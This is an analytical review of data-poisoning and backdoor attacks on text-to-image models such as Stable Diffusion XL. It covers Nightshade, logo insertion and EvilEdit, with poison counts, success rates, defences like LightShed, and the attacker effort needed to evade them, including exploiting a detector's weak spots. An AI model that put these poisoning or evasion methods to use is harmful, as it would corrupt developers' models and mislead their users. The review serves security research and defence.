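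*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make Stable Diffusion XL add a company's logo to its pictures when the prompt doesn't ask for one. The attacker edits the logo into existing images, leaves the captions unchanged and shares the dataset online for other people to use in fine-tuning. The main test used 3,000 images. The logo appeared in 10.5% of the model's output when a quarter of those images contained it, 25.6% when half did and 45% when all did.

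| Attack | Poison samples | Attacker's access | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | 100 images, added to 50,000 or 100,000 clean pairs | Can add images to the training data | Wrong picture for an everyday word | 85% of images wrong |
| Wu and colleagues | 5 to 50 images, with no clean data | Full control of fine-tuning | Hateful meme from a harmless prompt | 20 enough for all four memes |
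| Jang and colleagues | 750 to 3,000 images in a set of 3,000 | Supplies the dataset but doesn't train the model | Logo in pictures that didn't call for one | Logo in 10.5–45% of images |

The logo attack needed so much poison partly because it had to work for any prompt. Jang and colleagues also tried linking the logo to a common word, such as "backpack". When they put the logo in 5% of the training images, or about 150, it appeared in 48.5% of the output, slightly more than when they poisoned all 3,000 images without a linked word. When they put it in 1%, or about 30 images, it appeared in 8.5% of the output.

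## Can developers filter out or undo the poison?

The counts so far assume that every poison sample a developer collects stays in the training data, but developers can check their data before training or try to repair a poisoned model. Shan and colleagues tested several defences against Nightshade and found all of them weak. A later detector trained on Nightshade's output caught nearly every altered image.

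### General-purpose filters

Shan and colleagues made 300 poison samples for each concept and tested the defences on both the small model trained from scratch and Stable Diffusion XL. A filter's recall is the share of the poison it catches, its false positive rate is the share of clean data it removes by mistake, and its precision is the share of removed items that are poison. All the detection rates below are at a false positive rate of 10%.

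| Defence | How it works | Poison caught | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-loss filtering | Removes pairs on which a clean model makes unusually large errors | 47% | Under 5 points |
| Image-text alignment filtering | Removes pairs whose caption fits the image poorly | 47% | Under 4 points |
| Gradient outlier detection | Looks for pairs that would change the network's weights in unusual ways | Under 32% | – |
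| Recaptioning | Replaces every caption with one written by BLIP, an image-captioning model | – | Under 6 points |

High-loss filtering works poorly because the web has many odd but harmless pictures and captions that also produce large errors. Removing them could hurt the model, since it learns about unusual cases from them.

Alignment filtering caught 89% of the dirty-label samples, which are simply mislabelled images. It missed most Nightshade images because the alignment model still recognises the altered dog as a dog. The researchers suggest that an alignment model relies on broad features because it learns to match pictures with text, while an image generator's feature extractor keeps more fine detail because it learns to reconstruct pictures. They add that a developer might catch more poison with a customised alignment model, but they didn't build one.

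Precision was 73% for high-loss filtering and 63% for alignment filtering, but precision depends on how much poison is in the data. If 300 poison samples were mixed with 100,000 clean pairs, a filter with the same recall and false positive rate would remove about 141 poison samples and 10,000 clean pairs, so only 1.4% of what it removed would be poison. Ding and colleagues found a worse trade-off in their own data, where an alignment filter strict enough to remove half the poison also removed 21% of the clean pairs.

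The filters are stronger than the small drops in attack success suggest. A filter that catches 47% of 300 poisoned samples leaves 159, which is enough for Nightshade to stay close to its maximum effect. With 100 poisoned samples, the same filter would leave 53. Nightshade's success rate was 70–80% with 50 samples and 85% with 100, so the filter would lower the smaller attack's success rate by perhaps 5 to 15 points, which is still far from stopping it.

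Recaptioning should defeat plain mislabelling, because BLIP would presumably caption a photo of a cat as a cat. But it also captions a Nightshade image that looks like a dog as a dog, which restores the link the attacker wanted. Shan and colleagues point out that most captioning models are built on alignment models and so have the same weakness.

The group also considered watching for sudden increases in how often a concept appears. They compared random samples of 500,000 image-caption pairs from LAION-5B, two at a time, and found that more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. Adding 300 poison samples to the small model's training data changed the frequency of most poisoned concepts by less than 30%, so the poison was hard to tell from chance variation. Poison might be easier to detect when it targets a common word in a small update. By the earlier estimate, a batch of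 100,000 pairs would contain only about 100 clean "dog" images, so even 100 poison samples would double the count.

### A detector trained on Nightshade images

Shan and colleagues assumed that the developer could obtain Nightshade and the model used to make the poison, but none of the defences they tested learned from examples of Nightshade's output. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that does. Nightshade is a free public app, so anyone can run it on ordinary pictures to make as many matched pairs of clean and altered images as they want.

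LightShed uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds something from the compressed version. A normal autoencoder rebuilds the picture. This one learns to suppress the picture's content and rebuild only the alteration, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* explains. The program then calculates the Shannon entropy of the rebuilt alteration, a measure of how varied its pixel values are. For a clean image there should be almost nothing to rebuild, so the entropy should be low. If it exceeds a set threshold, the program flags the image and subtracts the alteration:

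x_clean = x − δ̂

Here x is the altered image and δ̂ is the network's estimate of what Nightshade added.

In tests, LightShed caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. A single network also worked on images from other tools, including Glaze. A miss rate of 0.02% is one image in 5,000, so the estimate probably rests on very few misses and could easily be off by a factor of two. Even at double that rate, LightShed would miss far less than the earlier filters, which missed at least half the poison and removed a tenth of the clean data.

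### How many images an attacker would have to supply

If a filter catches a share r of the poison, an attacker who needs N samples to survive must get about N/(1 − r) into the developer's collection. For 100 samples to survive a filter that catches 47%, the attacker needs about 190, which is a minor inconvenience. Against LightShed, the attacker needs about 500,000, which would take one graphics card almost 18 months to make at Nightshade's average speed. These samples would all have captions about dogs, and they would outnumber the clean pairs in the update that produced the figure of 100 by at least five to one.

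Corrupting a model trained from scratch would take even more images. The earlier extrapolation for "dog" in LAION-Aesthetic was about 12,000 poison samples. Getting that many past LightShed would take about 60 million poisoned images, a tenth the size of the whole dataset.

These figures depend on three assumptions:

- The developer knows which tool the attacker uses and has examples of its output.
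- The attacker keeps using the same method after the detector appears.
- Every poison image has the same, independent chance of escaping.

The last of these is the least certain. If LightShed tends to miss a certain kind of picture, an attacker who discovered this could post only that kind and might need little more than 100. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* gives some reason to expect such a pattern. It describes earlier work on another removal method, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an upscaling program. That method worked well on flat, smoothly shaded art and less well on highly textured pictures, which hide alterations better. But an attacker would need access to the detector to look for its weak spots, and the LightShed team shares its code only with researchers who ask for it.

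A developer may be able to undo the poison without knowing which tool made it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary models that turn one picture into another can defeat protective alterations, and may become more effective at this as they improve. If that holds for Nightshade, an attacker would gain less by changing the tool.

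The calculation also assumes that the developer discards flagged images. With LightShed, the developer could restore them and add them to the clean data. In the model trained from scratch, Nightshade needed poison equal to about 2% of the related clean images. If only 0.02% of the attacker's images stayed poisoned and the rest became ordinary pictures of dogs, the poison could never reach 2%, however many images the attacker posted. If the restoration is complete and the 2% rule holds at that scale, removing the poison is therefore much worse for an attacker than discarding the images.

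### Why the alterations are recognisable

Nightshade's changes are faint but follow a pattern. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations*, a study from the University of California, Davis, examined what LightShed responds to. The researchers took nine pictures in different styles and made four versions of each: clean, altered with Nightshade, altered with Glaze, and altered with Nightshade and then Glaze. They ran all 36 through LightShed without retraining it and recorded the activity inside the network.

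The network grouped the images mainly by what they showed, so an altered picture stayed close to its original. Within each group, the clean and Nightshade versions formed separate clusters. The altered images produced strong responses in the network's second and third layers, mostly in the same few channels across different pictures and styles. Deeper layers hardly responded. This suggests the detector relies on a recurring kind of texture rather than on a mismatch between the picture and its meaning.

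The team also used Fourier analysis, which breaks an image down into patterns of different fineness and direction. Nightshade and Glaze shifted energy along the directions that were already prominent in the picture, whereas random noise would spread its energy over all the patterns. Using both tools on the same image, as artists may do for extra protection, made the alteration easier to detect.

Nine originals are a small sample, and the researchers judged the clusters by eye from a two-dimensional plot. The work explains how one detector recognises the alterations, but another might use different clues. Still, the findings fit what Foerster told Fast Company Middle East in *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, that the alteration looks different in each image but the process behind it is always the same.

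One response is to make the alterations more random. According to the article, this could make the damage to the picture obvious to people, which would defeat the purpose for an artist. Foerster said that the team had thought about how to construct much stronger alterations but couldn't guarantee that nobody would find another way to break them. Developers also have an advantage because an image's alteration is fixed once it is online, and they can run newer detectors on it later.

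### The case for Nightshade as a deterrent

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade mainly as a way to discourage developers from using images without permission. Website owners can list their images for exclusion or ask web crawlers not to collect them, but developers can ignore these requests, and outsiders can't easily check whether they have. Blocking crawlers may also hide an artist's work from search engines. Poisoned images give developers a practical reason to respect the requests, because training on the images anyway might damage the model.

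The researchers also argue that Nightshade would be useful even if developers could detect it efficiently. The alteration would work as a "do-not-train" mark, because a developer who discards an altered image does what the artist wanted.

That argument holds for a developer who only filters, but not for one who uses LightShed to remove the alteration and then trains on the restored picture. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Foerster warned that artists who use Nightshade still risk having their work used without consent. The mark therefore keeps an image out of training only if the developer is willing to respect it, a weakness it shares with existing opt-out requests.

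The amount of checking required may also deter developers. Shan and colleagues point out that any detector has to process millions or billions of images. However, developers of large datasets already run an automatic check of how well each image matches its caption, so a second check would extend an existing process.

### Repairing a poisoned model

A developer who discovers the poison only after training has fewer options. Further training on clean data works slowly, as the test with 200,000 clean pairs showed. Shan and colleagues say that methods for making a model "unlearn" particular data don't yet work well at this scale. Ding and colleagues found that the usual defences neither prevented model implosion nor reversed it efficiently. They recommend going back to a copy saved before the attack.

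Going back to a saved copy loses little when the poison is in an update to an existing model, which is where Nightshade needs the fewest samples. If 100 poison images spoil an update of 100,000 pairs, the developer loses that update but keeps everything the model learned before it. The developer still has to find the poison before repeating the update, or it will spoil the update again. A model trained from scratch on poisoned data is harder to fix because it may have been trained on some of the poison before the developer saved the first copy.

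Researchers have made more progress on repairing backdoors. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first checks for unusual behaviour while the model generates an image. A diffusion model's noise predictions normally change little from one step to the next, but when a prompt contains a backdoor trigger, the difference between successive predictions jumps at certain steps. The detector compares this difference with its usual range, calculated from 500 clean prompts.

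The repair needs only one prompt that the detector has flagged. A language model expands it into 100 more detailed variants. For each variant, the compromised model and a second model that responds normally to the prompt both generate an image. A short round of training then moves the compromised model's predictions towards the normal image and away from the corrupted one, but only at the steps where the detector found a problem. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, this took about three minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

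Wang and colleagues also repaired four backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion XL:

| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Attack success before and after | FID on ordinary prompts before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | Adds a fixed patch to the image | 100% → 0% | 58.5 → 64.9 |
| BadT2I, sentence | Adds a fixed patch to the image | 100% → 0% | 63.6 → 65.2 |
| EvilEdit | "Beautiful dog" produces a zebra | 65.1% → 5.5% | 58.8 → 62.3 |
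| PersonalBKD | Turns a dog into a toy dog | 98.6% → 2.5% | 61.0 → 61.0 |

The repair nearly eliminated all four backdoors, with a small loss of image quality on ordinary prompts. EvilEdit is the most similar to Nightshade because it replaces one animal with another. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an existing method that erases the bad association cut EvilEdit's success rate from 47% to under 1%, but it made images for ordinary prompts much worse, raising FID from 36 to 112 (lower is better). The repair cut the success rate to 4% and raised FID only to 44.

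None of these tests involved Nightshade, and the detection step may not work on it. Against EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion XL, the detector classified only 66% of prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model poisoned with Nightshade also has no trigger that separates normal from corrupted behaviour, because the ordinary word itself produces the wrong images. The repair step might still work, because a user would soon notice if a prompt for a dog produced a cat, and an earlier version of the model could supply the normal images. However, a developer who had that earlier version could go back to it instead.

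### Evidence outside the laboratory

Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in five days, so many people wanted to use it. By 2025, Nightshade and Glaze together had passed 8.8 million downloads, according to the LightShed team, but that total doesn't separate the two tools. Download counts also don't measure how many altered images people posted, how many a developer collected, or how many survived filtering. Even if many survived, they might have little effect unless their creators had coordinated to target the same terms, as Shan and colleagues suggest, and separate users may not do that.

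The main measurements of Nightshade's strength still come from one laboratory, since Ding and colleagues belong to the same group as the tool's creators. The attacks in *Awakening the Hydra* used Nightshade on many concepts in an older model, so they don't test whether 100 samples can corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL. LightShed tested whether a program can find and remove the alterations, not how many altered images it takes to corrupt a model.

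Many newer generators are diffusion transformers, which replace the older denoising network with the type of network used in language models. No published study appears to have tested Nightshade on one. The nearest evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who planted two BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a diffusion transformer, and detected them with 77% and 85% accuracy. This shows that training can plant a hidden association in such a model, but not how many Nightshade images it would take to change what the model draws for an everyday word. These models also use newer feature extractors, so poison made for an older one might be less effective.

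Greater use of captioning models could give attackers another way to poison training data. If an altered photo of a dog led the captioning model to write "cat", the developer's own software would create a mislabelled pair without a false caption from the attacker. An alignment filter with the same weakness might let the pair through. Researchers have begun to study this kind of attack. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper on poisoning image generators through "adversarial mislabeling". Like plain mislabelling, this method might need more images than Nightshade does, but recaptioning wouldn't defend against it.

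Shan and colleagues and Ding and colleagues experimented on models they had trained or updated themselves, so their results can't show whether Nightshade has harmed a generator in public use. Outsiders would struggle to tell, because a developer who tested a new version on common words would probably notice that "dog" produced cats and hold it back. Shan and colleagues also told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the attack before publishing it, which gave the companies time to prepare.
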